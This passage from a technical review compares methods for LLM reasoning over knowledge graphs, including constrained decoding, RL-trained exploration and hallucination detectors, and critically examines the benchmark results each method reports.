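In the example with Alice, "married to → Bob" only has to pass the low threshold at first. The network then identifies "father of → Charlie" as a match for the question and passes information back to Bob, which raises the score of the marriage triple. A triple that misses the high threshold in one round can return in the next, but any triple the language model explicitly rejects is permanently removed.

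Hong and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-4o writing the answers. The scores are Hits@1.

| Version | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Full FoG | 80.2% | 89.7% |
| No feedback from distant entities | 68.4% | 86.9% |
| No memory between rounds | 67.1% | 88.9% |

Every row uses the same language model, so this is good evidence that feedback improves the search. As expected, the benefit appears on the dataset with longer questions.

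Comparisons with other systems are less even. The paper's most prominent claim, a 16.58% improvement on CWQ, is a relative gain in Hit from 75.0% to 87.4%, or 12.4 points. The 75.0% belongs to Plan-on-Graph, a step-by-step system from 2024 that can correct its own path. *KG-Reasoner* (Wang and Yu, 2026) lists the same 75.0% as Hits@1. If that is right, it should be compared with FoG's Hits@1 with GPT-4, which is 78.4%, and the gain is only 3.4 points.

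Another difference is that Hong and colleagues trained their scoring network on the correct paths for each dataset's training questions, while ToG and FiDeLiS had no such training. Hong and colleagues describe their results as achieved without task-specific fine-tuning, but that is true only of the language model. To use their method on a private graph, someone would first have to collect questions with known paths.

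FoG does make fewer calls than ToG, averaging 2.8 per question on CWQ compared with 22.6 in tests by Hong and colleagues. Their ToG average is well above the one Sun and colleagues measured, so Hong and colleagues may have run a larger search or counted differently. Even compared with Sun and colleagues' lower average, FoG makes about a fifth as many calls.

### Better search or a better model

Several of these systems have results with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so we can compare the effect of changing the search with the effect of changing the model. The scores below are Hits@1, and the ToG row uses whichever of ToG and ToG-R scored higher.

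| Method | CWQ, GPT-3.5 | CWQ, GPT-4 | WebQSP, GPT-3.5 | WebQSP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 58.9% | 69.5% | 76.2% | 82.6% |
| FiDeLiS | 63.1% | 71.5% | 79.3% | 84.4% |
| Paths-over-Graph | 74.7% | 81.4% | 93.9% | 96.7% |
| FoG | not tested | 78.4% | not tested | 90.2% |

On CWQ, upgrading ToG from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 adds 10.6 points, while switching from ToG to FiDeLiS and keeping GPT-3.5 adds 4.2. The stronger model therefore helps more than FiDeLiS's better search. However, Paths-over-Graph with GPT-3.5 outperforms ToG with GPT-4 on both datasets, which suggests a real improvement in the search.

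The rows are still not strictly comparable. OpenAI updated both models between the papers, and the FiDeLiS results in the GPT-4 columns come from GPT-4 Turbo. The 96.7% on WebQSP is also hard to trust, given how many faulty questions Zhang and colleagues found in the dataset. Lenient scoring may partly explain the high figure.

### Training a model to explore and backtrack

In the systems above, a fixed program controls the search and calls the language model for individual decisions. Two projects from 2026 instead use reinforcement learning to train the model to manage its own exploration. The model attempts each question many times, and training adjusts it to make high-reward attempts more likely.

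Wang and Yu's KG-Reasoner does all its searching within one continuous passage of reasoning. When the model needs a fact, it writes the name of an entity between special markers, and a program inserts relevant triples from the graph. If the results look wrong, the model can trigger backtracking. The program then returns to the previous entity on the path and supplies a different continuation, going back further if necessary. In the example with Alice, a model that had gone from her school to the head teacher could return to Alice and try the marriage.

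To teach this behavior, Wang and Yu inserted errors into correct chains of reasoning and fine-tuned the model on the errors together with their corrections. They then trained it with a reward that has three parts:

reward = min(0.5 × number of searches, 0.8) + 0.5 for correct formatting + 1 for a correct answer

A correct, well-formatted answer earns a reward of 1.5 from memory, 2.0 after one search and 2.3 after two. This gives the model a reason to consult the graph even when it already knows the answer, and to search twice when one search is enough. The model gets no credit for finding the right path.

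Wang and Yu compared three versions with the same underlying model, Qwen3-30B:

| Version | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls, in the style of ToG | 67.7% | 82.1% |
| One passage of reasoning, no backtracking | 75.3% | 91.9% |
| One passage of reasoning, with backtracking | 78.1% | 93.2% |

The paper attributes the first jump to continuous reasoning. But another of its tables, for datasets based on Wikidata, labels the corresponding gain over a fixed pipeline as the effect of reinforcement learning. If the versions here differ in the same way, training may have contributed as much as the new format.

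Backtracking adds 2.9 points on CWQ and 1.3 on WebQSP, with similar gains for a smaller Llama model. But according to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o helped select entities only in the main experiments, and the bottom row of the table is identical to the main results on all four datasets in the comparison. Either GPT-4o had no effect or the row includes its help. If the row includes its help, some of the apparent benefit of backtracking could come from GPT-4o.

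KG-Reasoner's program also looks ahead. It ranks entities partly by their neighbors in the graph, much as FiDeLiS does, but with a trained network. Removing the neighbors lowered Hits@1 on CWQ by 2.5 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama. These drops and the small gain in Sui and colleagues' test suggest that looking one hop ahead adds a few points at most on these questions.

*Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of autonomous exploration that uses no step-by-step retrieval. The prompt contains the question and an extract of the graph, and the model explores by reasoning about the triples in that extract. Yan and colleagues first fine-tuned small models on reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained them with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage used the F1 score of the answer as the reward, and the second added a bonus for including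 the triples on a correct path.

A program found candidate training paths by searching for routes between the topic entity and the known answer, and Gemini rejected those that didn't fit the question's meaning. This should remove many of the coincidental paths that RoG learned from, such as using "place of death" to answer where Kant was born. The bonus is cruder, because a triple counts as found if the names of both entities and the relation appear anywhere in the reasoning. A model that wrote "Australia is the capital of Canberra" would get full credit for (Canberra, capital of, Australia).

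Reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yan and colleagues call their main score Hit@1, but they define it as whether any correct answer appears in the output, so it corresponds to Hit.

| Model | CWQ Hit | CWQ F1 | WebQSP Hit | WebQSP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned only | 70.5% | 62.1% | 86.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full training | 86.6% | 77.9% | 92.8% | 81.3% |
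| GPT-5 with the same input | 74.1% | 67.6% | 86.1% | 77.5% |

The first two rows use the same base model, so the 16-point gain on CWQ comes from training. The comparison with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025, is less informative because GPT-5 had only the prompt. The small model trained on questions and answers from these datasets, so it could learn their conventions, including any recurring errors.

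Most of the gain seems to come from rewarding correct answers rather than correct paths. Removing the path bonus lowered Hit by only 1.1 points on CWQ and 2.6 on WebQSP, although Yan and colleagues call the bonus critical. Their ablation table also appears to mix base models, since the full system's scores match its Qwen version on CWQ and its Llama version on WebQSP.

The bonus helped the model find more of the right facts. On CWQ, the model found 61.5% of the correct triples after fine-tuning, 68.9% after training on answers alone, and 72.3% with the bonus. With the bonus, it also explored slightly fewer triples for each correct one, 2.89 compared with 3.03 after training on answers alone.

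Long questions seem to benefit most. On CWQ questions with four or more hops, Explore-on-Graph scored 76.8%, only 6.7 points below its score on one-hop questions. In the same test, Graph-constrained Reasoning dropped from 79.0% on one-hop questions to 47.7% on those with four or more. That test may understate the older system's performance, because its overall score there is 68.2%, compared with 75.8% in the same paper's main results.

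### How much of the path the model needs to see

Better choices at each hop do not stop prompts from growing as the search gets deeper. Many systems put the whole path so far into every prompt, although the program already has an exact copy. In *Bounded Path Context*, Shan and Luo (2026) tested whether the model needs to see the whole path.

Shan and Luo's program shows the model the question, the current entity, the available relations and the last *K* hops of the path. With *K* = 0, the model can't see how the search reached the current entity, but the program still stores complete paths and includes them in the prompt for the final answer. Shan and Luo varied *K* while keeping the graph, beam width, maximum depth and answer format the same, which makes this one of the most tightly controlled experiments on beam search over graphs.

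With the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, showing the model little or none of its path so far worked at least as well as showing all of it. On WebQSP, F1 was 48.7% with one hop visible, 48.5% with none and 47.2% with the full path. On CWQ, it was 28.7% with no history and 27.4% with the full path. The best settings also used 9.7% fewer input tokens (pieces of text) on WebQSP and 12.1% fewer on CWQ. The differences in F1 are small, and between 71% and 84% of questions got the same score whatever the length of the history, so it is safer to conclude only that hiding most of the path did not lower F1.

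A model with 4 billion parameters did best with one hop of history, worse with the full path, and worst with none. The question about Alice shows why one hop can matter. Suppose the search has reached Bob and the options include "father of". The last hop alone shows whether Bob is Alice's husband, in which case that relation probably leads to her child, or her brother, in which case it leads to a niece or nephew.

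The low F1 scores come partly from a very simple search. The program sorts an entity's relations alphabetically and shows the model only the first 50. If an entity has many relations, a Freebase name beginning with "people" could miss the cutoff while one beginning with "award" made it, regardless of relevance. The program also trims excess paths without scoring them. A system with better pruning might make either more or less use of the history. Two model sizes are too few to predict how much history a larger model would need.

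## Can a model be stopped from writing a path that is not in the graph?

A program can stop a model from writing an invalid path by restricting which words it can write next. RoG's planner has no such restriction, and by one count a third of the steps it wrote were invalid. Step-by-step search avoids invalid steps by listing the real options at every hop, but it needs many model calls. In Graph-constrained Reasoning (GCR), which Luo and colleagues presented in 2025, the model writes a whole path in one go, as in RoG, while a program blocks anything that would take the path outside the graph.

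### How GCR restricts the model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks from the likely ones. GCR adds a filter before the pick:

1. Starting from the topic entities, a program collects every path of up to two hops.
2. It writes each path as a line of text, with markers at the start and end, and splits the line into tokens.
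3. It stores the results in a prefix tree, or trie, in which lines that begin with the same tokens share a branch.
4. While the model writes a path, the program looks up which tokens continue the current branch and sets the probability of all others to zero.
5. When the model writes the end marker, the filter switches off and the model writes a "hypothesis answer" freely.

In symbols, the probability of a path *w* and an answer *a* to question *q* is

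*P*(*a*, *w* | *q*) = *P*(*a* | *q*, *w*) × Π *P*(*w*ᵢ | *q*, *w*₁…*w*ᵢ₋₁) × *C*(*w*₁…*w*ᵢ)

where the product runs over the tokens of the path. *C* is 1 if the text up to token *i* is the beginning of a stored path, and 0 otherwise. The answer term has no *C* in it.

The prompt contains the question and its topic entities but no triples, so the graph affects the path only through the filter. The program needs direct access to the token probabilities, which open models such as Llama provide but most commercial services do not.

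### Decoding a path by hand

Suppose the question is again who Alice's child is, and the tree contains two paths. For simplicity, each name or relation is one token, and the tree leaves out paths that stop after one hop.

```
Alice
├── married to ── Bob ── father of ── Charlie
└── school ── Hill Primary ── head teacher ── Erin
```

The model has never read about Alice, so it has sensible expectations about relations but can only guess at names. These probabilities are made up:

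| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Tokens in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | mother of 0.50, married to 0.30, school 0.10, others 0.10 | married to, school |
| Alice → married to | David 0.60, Bob 0.20, others 0.20 | Bob |
| Alice → married to → Bob | father of 0.70, brother of 0.20, others 0.10 | father of |
| Alice → married to → Bob → father of | Emma 0.40, Charlie 0.05, others 0.55 | Charlie |

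Without the filter, a program that always takes the most probable token starts with "mother of" and then adds the most probable name, perhaps Emma. The resulting path, "Alice → mother of → Emma", is plausible but not in the graph.

The filter sets the probability of "mother of" to zero because the graph has no such triple for Alice. The most likely remaining option is "married to". After that, the tree allows only one token at each step, so the path has to continue to Bob and Charlie, even though the model gave "Charlie" a probability of only 0.05.

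After filtering, the remaining probabilities can also be rescaled to add up to 1. "Married to" then gets 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75 and each later step gets 1, so the whole path has a probability of 0.75. Without the filter, its probability was 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.0021.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove a general version of this for final answers. Filtering and rescaling never lower the right answer's probability unless the constraint excludes that answer, in which case its probability becomes zero. The same arithmetic applies to a path, but a more likely path does not guarantee a better answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that accuracy could rise or fall when a constraint removes some good lines of reasoning and keeps some bad ones.

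Rescaling makes no difference when a program follows a single path, but it can change how several paths rank. Luo and colleagues' formula multiplies the original probabilities without rescaling. If the model gave the three later steps of the school path 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20, that path would score 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.0024 and rank above the marriage. Using the original probabilities penalizes paths through names that the model could not have guessed. Rescaling has the opposite weakness, since a step with only one permitted token gets a probability of 1 however low its original probability was.

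### Ten paths in one call, and a second model

GCR keeps ten paths so that it depends less on the top-ranked one. It generates them with beam search, which computes next-token probabilities for ten partial texts in parallel, removes tokens the tree doesn't allow, and keeps the ten best continuations. Each text ends as a complete path with its own hypothesis answer. This takes one model call, whereas ToG needs a new prompt for each pruning decision. Generating more paths still takes longer. On WebQSP, the time per question rose from 1.4 seconds with one path to 7.8 seconds with 20.

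Ten hypothesis answers are too many for most questions, as about 70% of CWQ questions have only one expected answer. GCR therefore gives the ten paths and their hypotheses to a larger general model, which writes the final answer with no constraint. Luo and colleagues tested what each model contributes, using ChatGPT as the answering model:

| Version | WebQSP precision | WebQSP recall | CWQ precision | CWQ recall |
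|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GCR | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.1% | 66.6% |
| Path model only | 58.0% | 70.1% | 32.8% | 64.3% |
| Answering model only, given all two-hop paths | 66.3% | 50.2% | 40.8% | 37.9% |

On CWQ, the answering model nearly doubles precision and hardly changes recall, so it mainly rejects wrong hypotheses there. On WebQSP, recall also rises by almost seven points, so the model must have added right answers that were not among the hypotheses, either from the paths or from its training.

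### Accuracy and cost

With ChatGPT writing the answers, GCR reached a Hit of 92.6% on WebQSP and 72.7% on CWQ. With GPT-4o-mini, it reached 92.2% and 75.8%. The best earlier CWQ score in the paper's comparison was 69.5%, from EffiQA, a system that explores the graph step by step.

F1, which also takes wrong answers into account, improved much less. GCR's best F1 scores were 74.1% on WebQSP and 61.7% on CWQ, 0.6 and 1.3 points above the best earlier system.

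Luo and colleagues measured how much computation several methods use on WebQSP. Three use embedding tools to pick the ten paths most similar to the question, and GNN-RAG picks paths with a small graph neural network. The token counts cover input only.

| Method | Input tokens | Model calls | Seconds per question | Hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | 231 | 2 | 3.60 | 92.6% |
| RoG | 521 | 2 | 2.60 | 85.7% |
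| GNN-RAG | 414 | 1 | 1.52 | 85.7% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 330 | 1 | 1.77 | 79.0% |
| ToG | 7,069 | 11.6 | 16.14 | 75.1% |
| BGE embeddings | 357 | 1 | 1.05 | 72.7% |
| SentenceBERT embeddings | 293 | 1 | 0.87 | 66.9% |

GCR was more than four times as fast as ToG and used about a thirtieth of the input. It was a second slower than RoG and two to four times slower than the embedding tools. The table excludes training time, which was 14.5 hours on two A100 processors for GCR's path model. ToG and the embedding tools need no training on the dataset.

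The tools in the embedding rows chose from all the paths within two hops of the topic entities, the same kind of pool that GCR stores in its tree, so every path they returned was in the graph. Their Hit was still 14 to 26 points lower than GCR's. Since validity was equal, the gap must come from other differences, most likely GCR's better choice of paths and its training on the dataset's questions.

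### Valid paths and right answers

GCR can only produce valid paths, so its faithful reasoning ratio, the share of right answers that come with a valid path, is 100%. When Luo and colleagues removed the filter, the ratio on CWQ fell to 48.1%, while Hit stayed almost the same. On WebQSP, both the ratio and Hit fell.

On CWQ, about half of the right answers came with a partly invented path, and preventing this produced hardly any more right answers. One possible reason is that the answering model can ignore a bad path or answer from memory. Another is that the filter also blocks the correct path for some of CWQ's longer questions. The filter still helps readers check the reasoning.

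An untrained path model gives clearer evidence that validity is not enough. Luo and colleagues applied the same filter to models with and without training on the task, and had ChatGPT write the final answers to WebQSP's questions:

| Path model | Hit | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 28.3% | 10.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a few examples in the prompt | 33.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 38.5% | 12.5% |
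| Qwen2-0.5B, trained | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 92.7% | 73.1% |

The filter made every path valid in all five rows. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's Hit by 64 points, and a trained model with half a billion parameters far outperformed an untrained one with 70 billion. In the same paper, ChatGPT reached 59.3% without a graph, so the untrained models' valid paths made its answers much worse. Random paths hurt RoG's results similarly on this dataset.

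Like RoG's planner, GCR's path model learned from shortest paths, some of which reach the answer by coincidence. One of the paper's own success stories may show the effect. The question is who Niall Ferguson's wife is. Without the filter, the model invented a child and a second parent, and gave the wrong answer:

Niall Ferguson → children → Mabel Rose Ferguson → parents → Alyssa Mastromonaco

With the filter, it wrote a valid path and gave the expected answer:

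Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali

The filter corrected the names in the path but not the reasoning. The valid path shows that Ferguson and Hirsi Ali have a son, not that they are married. Ferguson also has children from an earlier marriage, and if the graph lists them, an equally valid path leads to his former wife. Freebase records marriages through an unnamed node, so a path through the marriage would also take two hops, and training on shortest paths does not teach the model to prefer it.

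### Decoding on Graphs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, use a similar filter with a looser idea of what the model should write. They define a well-formed chain as a sequence of triples that meets two conditions:

1. Every triple is in the graph.
2. Every triple includes an entity that is named in the question or has appeared in an earlier triple.

A well-formed chain can branch, unlike a path. If Bob has two children in the graph, one chain can contain (Alice, married to, Bob), (Bob, father of, Charlie) and (Bob, father of, Dana), whereas GCR would need two paths to cover both children.

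The tree starts with only the triples that involve a topic entity. After the model completes a triple, the program adds every triple that involves either of that triple's entities, so there is no fixed limit on the number of hops. Between triples the filter is off, and the model comments on what it has found until it writes a marker that opens the next triple. The program sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity before converting scores to probabilities, so those tokens get zero probability and the rest still sum to one.

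An example in *Decoding on Graphs* shows the benefit of a growing tree. Asked which country the mother of Prince Nikolaus Wilhelm of Nassau came from, Llama-3.1-8B wrote three triples that led from the prince to Princess Pauline of Württemberg, then to her birthplace of Stuttgart, and then to the Kingdom of Württemberg. A tree limited to two hops from the prince would have stopped at Stuttgart.

The method needs no training, but the prompt must include three worked examples and the whole extract of the graph, which Li and colleagues cut to about 120 triples per question. Their main comparison tests the filter well because it uses the same prompt with and without the filter. The scores are Hits@1 with one chain per question. For 2WikiMultihop, a set of multi-hop questions, a language model built the graphs from Wikipedia passages.

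| Model | Filter | WebQSP | CWQ | 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | off | 89.9% | 72.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | on | 91.1% | 75.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | off | 88.1% | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | on | 90.3% | 70.8% | 82.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | off | 92.2% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | on | 92.7% | 73.8% | 83.0% |

The filter raised every model's score on every dataset, by 2 to 3.5 points on the two harder ones. On the 2WikiMultihop questions with annotated reasoning, 11% to 20% of the triples generated without the filter broke one of the two conditions, and none did with it. As with GCR on CWQ, removing many invalid steps had a much smaller effect on the answers.

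These scores are not comparable with GCR's because Li and colleagues removed every question whose expected answer was missing from the extract, leaving 2,617 of CWQ's 3,531 test questions. They wanted to test reasoning over the graph, and had found that models answered from internal knowledge when the graph offered no plausible answer. The filter does not prevent models from doing this because it is off when they write their conclusions.

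### New graphs and larger trees

Because the tree supplies the relation names, GCR can switch to another graph without learning new ones. Luo and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from each of three datasets, using the path model they had trained on Freebase.

| Answering model | FreebaseQA | CommonsenseQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 85% | 79% | 64% |
| GCR with ChatGPT | 92% | 85% | 66% |
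| GPT-4o-mini alone | 89% | 91% | 75% |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 94% | 79% |

Only the last two columns involve an unfamiliar graph, since FreebaseQA uses Freebase. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GCR got two more questions right with ChatGPT and four more with GPT-4o-mini. With only 100 questions, chance could explain either gain. Luo and colleagues suggest that a specialized medical graph requires knowledge the path model lacks. This would fit the results for untrained models, which had all the right names in the tree and still chose poorly.

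Luo and colleagues found that building a two-hop tree for each question took an average of only 0.28 seconds, including the time to find the topic entities, and about half a megabyte of storage. But the number of paths multiplies with each hop, and trees of up to three hops took about five times as much space.

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 800 million Wikidata facts into a single tree instead of building one for each question. The tree takes up 95 gigabytes on disk. It stores separate facts, not paths, and the model writes them one at a time while it reasons. To answer when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model first writes the fact that names Danny Boyle and then the one that gives his birth date.

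One of the paper's examples also shows how a filter can correct a relation's name. After "Danny Boyle", the model's most probable next token was "born", which would have led to a wrong date. No stored fact continues that way, so the program took "date", the start of Wikidata's "date of birth", and the model then followed the tree to October 20, 1956. RoG's exact lookup would have found nothing for "born".

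Pozzi and colleagues report that the filter adds only about 1% to the time the model takes. Keeping the delay that small depends on careful engineering, since *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) warns that simple versions of such trees cause severe delays on the processors that run language models. The tree stores token numbers, so models with different vocabularies need separate trees.

### What "zero hallucination" guarantees

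Luo and colleagues describe GCR as reasoning with "zero hallucination". Any path the model completes is in the tree, so each of its steps was a triple in the graph when the program built the tree. This guarantee does not depend on the model's ability, and it holds even when the answer is wrong. In their survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee does not cover the hypothesis answers, the final answer, or whether a path fits the question.

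GCR can follow a path that exists in the graph but doesn't answer the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, it followed her government positions to their jurisdiction and answered "Queensland". The expected answer was the electoral district of South Brisbane. Luo and colleagues had a language model rate how logically GCR's paths connected questions to answers, and the average rating was 3.9 out of 5.

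The filter also prevents the model from reporting that nothing in the tree is relevant, because once the filter is on, the model has to complete one of the stored paths. When the graph had no triple naming the actor who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*, GCR answered "Ken Barlow". Pozzi and colleagues' prompt tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it finds no supporting facts, but the filter does not enforce this instruction.

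GCR cannot write paths of three or more hops, so its guarantee does not cover them. Luo and colleagues chose a limit of two hops because longer paths lowered accuracy on WebQSP. But no WebQSP question needs more than two hops, so longer paths could only add noise there. About a fifth of CWQ's questions need three or four hops. On those, GCR's F1 was 43.8%, higher than RoG's 37.8% but lower than its own 62.4% on two-hop questions. GCR can still answer some of them because a second topic entity is closer to the answer, or because the answering model already knows the answer. Luo and colleagues suggest splitting long questions into shorter ones, each with its own small tree.

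Nothing restricts what the answering model writes. It can misread a valid path, prefer a wrong hypothesis, or ignore all ten paths and answer from what it learned in training. The guarantee also depends on the program starting from the right entity, since a question about one George Wilson could produce ten valid paths about another. The filter also enforces false triples as strictly as true ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that gaps and errors in the graph can produce false positives, which a system would need outside evidence to detect.

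## Does the final answer rest on the paths supplied?

GCR guarantees only that the path is valid, so the final answer needs a separate check. Establishing whether the model used the path is much harder than establishing whether the path is valid, because a right answer looks the same whether it came from the path or from the model's memory.

### Supported answers and true answers

An answer is supported if it follows from the paths supplied to the model, whether or not it is true. If someone asks for the birthplace of Alice's husband, there are four possible outcomes:

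| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The path leads from Alice to Bob to Leeds. The model answers "Leeds", which is Bob's birthplace. | The path leads to Leeds because someone entered the wrong city. The model answers "Leeds", but Bob comes from York. |
| Unsupported | The paths contain only Bob's employer. The model answers "Leeds" from memory and is right. | The path leads to Leeds, Bob's real birthplace. The model answers "York". |

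Every path here is valid, including the one with the wrong city. Hits@1 would count both true answers as correct, but a reader could confirm only one of them from the paths.

A supplied path can also support an answer without the model having used it. A model that learned Bob's birthplace in training might answer "Leeds" without relying on a path that leads to the same city.

### How often ToG answers from memory

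Sun and colleagues attributed about 20% of ToG's right answers across CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA to the model's memory alone, and about 7% to a mix of memory and paths. In one mixed case, the model relied on memory to place the Pittsburgh Steelers in Pennsylvania. So the paths lacked at least one necessary fact for roughly a quarter of the right answers.

The model could have relied on memory more often than reported. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they sorted the answers. If they credited the path whenever it contained the answer, they would have missed cases in which the model would have given the same answer without the path. They also left out wrong answers, so the analysis doesn't show how often the model ignored a good path and made a mistake.

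### What happens when someone changes the graph

Researchers can test whether an answer comes from the supplied paths or the model's memory by changing a fact in the graph. If they change Bob's birthplace from Leeds to Bristol, a model that answers "Bristol" has followed the graph, and one that answers "Leeds" has probably relied on memory. Accuracy on well-known facts can't show which source the model used, because the graph and the model's memory usually give the same answer.

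In a master's thesis from Milan, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro ran this test on WebQSP. Without a graph, GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer to 76% of the questions and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano to 58%. These figures understate the models' accuracy. Dell'Oro examined 100 of the answers marked wrong and found that only 29 were truly wrong, while 44 were correct answers that the dataset had omitted or recorded incorrectly.

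Dell'Oro made four altered versions of the data. In each, a program replaced the expected answers everywhere they appeared in the question's graph, so the relations leading to them stayed intact:

- **Slight:** a language model wrote a similar name, or the program moved a year by 3 or multiplied a number by 1.5.
- **Significant:** the new name was less similar, years moved by 30 and numbers tripled.
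- **Comical:** the new name was absurd, years moved by 100 and numbers grew fifty-fold.
- **Uncomprehensible:** a meaningless string of eight characters replaced each name, while years and numbers changed as in the comical version.

GPT-4.1-nano answered all 1,462 questions that remained after cleaning, using paths from either GCR or RoG. Dell'Oro then checked whether each answer matched the altered fact, the original fact or neither.

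| Version of the graph | GCR: altered | GCR: original | GCR: neither | RoG: altered | RoG: original | RoG: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 26% | 50% | 21% | 30% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 37% | 39% | 20% | 41% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 27% | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Uncomprehensible | 24% | 21% | 55% | 7% | 35% | 58% |

With the unaltered graph, the same model gave an expected answer to 87% of the questions with GCR and 80% with RoG. Even a slight change to the graph lowered these figures by 23 to 30 points, although the altered facts were just as easy to reach. The last row is the least informative about memory, since refusing to name "7f3a09c2" as someone's birthplace is arguably sensible.

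The larger GPT-4.1 did not follow the graph much more closely. On the three readable versions, it gave the altered answer to 57–62% of questions with GCR and 40–42% with RoG. Dell'Oro tested it on only 86 questions, so each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

The clearest evidence of memory overriding a path comes from questions that the model had answered correctly without the graph and for which the prompt contained a correct path. On the readable versions, GPT-4.1-nano with GCR gave the altered answer to 59–72% of these questions and the true answer to 11–13%. With RoG, it gave the altered answer to 46–57% and the true answer to 24–31%.

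The remaining 17–30% of answers matched neither fact, so memory isn't the only reason that models depart from the paths. The prompt contains several paths, and models probably sometimes choose an unaltered name elsewhere in them because it looks more plausible than the altered one. It fits this explanation that, with GCR, the model gave the altered answer to 58–67% of the questions it had got wrong without the graph, close to the rate when it knew the true answer.

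Dell'Oro also separated failures to find a path from failures to use one. On the altered graphs, 75–81% of GPT-4.1-nano's errors with GCR, and 76–86% with RoG, came after the system had supplied at least one correct path. These shares may be too high, because any path containing a shortest route from the topic entity to the answer counted as correct. A shortest route can pass through an irrelevant relation, as in the example of Kant's birthplace, and ignoring such a path is not a mistake.

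Changing the names also affected GCR's search, which found a correct path for 95% of questions in the original graph but only 85% when the answers' names were replaced with meaningless strings. GCR's path model writes entity names, and it gives strange names low probabilities even when the filter allows them. RoG's rate stayed at 87% throughout because its planner writes only relations.

The thesis provides little evidence about ToG, which produced no path for 77% of questions with GPT-4.1-nano and 50% with GPT-4.1. Sun and colleagues got far better results with older models, so the thesis's setup may have caused these failures.

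### Detecting unsupported answers

Researchers can test a system in a laboratory by altering facts, but a user needs a warning about a particular answer. Two detectors from 2026 are designed to give such warnings using a graph neural network, a small network that passes information along the links of a graph.

In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first had people label hallucinations in responses from ToG, StructGPT and Readi, which edits its proposed path when the graph lacks one of the steps. The systems were answering questions from the GrailQA, WebQSP and QALD-10 datasets. On average, 29.65% of the responses contained a hallucination.

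In one example, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. The retrieved triples contained the answer, since they linked PLS Inc to several events and identified MarketMakers as a business conference. The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo based on its name, with the explanation that it "sounds like a business-focused event".

Zhu and colleagues' detector, LUCID, checks the answering model's attention scores for signs of this. These scores are internal numbers that set how strongly each part of the prompt influences the model's output.

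1. A program averages the attention that the answer's tokens give to each entity and relation in the retrieved graph. It keeps a separate average for each of the model's many attention units, called heads.
2. A small language model scores how similar each relation is in meaning to the question.
3. The graph neural network combines these numbers along the triples and outputs a probability that the response contains a hallucination.

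Zhu and colleagues trained LUCID on Readi's responses to CWQ questions and tested it on all nine combinations of system and dataset. They compared it with 15 other detectors, including a language model asked to judge the response, SelfCheckGPT (which checks whether repeated answers agree), and several tools that compare a response with its source text. LUCID ranked first in all nine tests by the average of three scores.

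However, LUCID's accuracy averaged about 73%, only modestly better than the roughly 70% that a program would get by never reporting a hallucination. A fairer measure is AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random sound one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while LUCID's ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 and was the best in six of the nine tests.

Even an imperfect detector can save money. Zhu and colleagues had a small model answer every question and sent only the responses that LUCID flagged to a much larger model. On WebQSP with ToG, this raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.2% and cost $27. Using the large model for every question gave 74.3% accuracy and cost $64.

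LUCID needs the answering model's attention scores, which commercial services do not normally provide. Attention is also only indirect evidence, because a model can attend to a triple and then answer from memory. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, replacing the attention scores with random numbers made the detector much worse, so the scores carry useful information.

*KG-Guard* describes a detector that uses only the question, the retrieved graph and the proposed answers, without access to the answering model's internals. The detector marks the topic entities and proposed answers in the graph and adds a node for the question, linked to the topic entities. A graph neural network then passes information between neighboring nodes, and a classifier gives each proposed answer its own probability of being wrong. If a system names Charlie, Dana and Erin as Bob's children, the detector can flag only Erin.

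The main test used answers that Llama-4-Scout gave when using KAPING, the triple-retrieval system from the first section. The questions came from WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a Polish dataset based on Wikidata. The scores below are F1 scores for finding wrong answers.

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 10 repeated answers | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
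| RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, given the model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Flagging every answer | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

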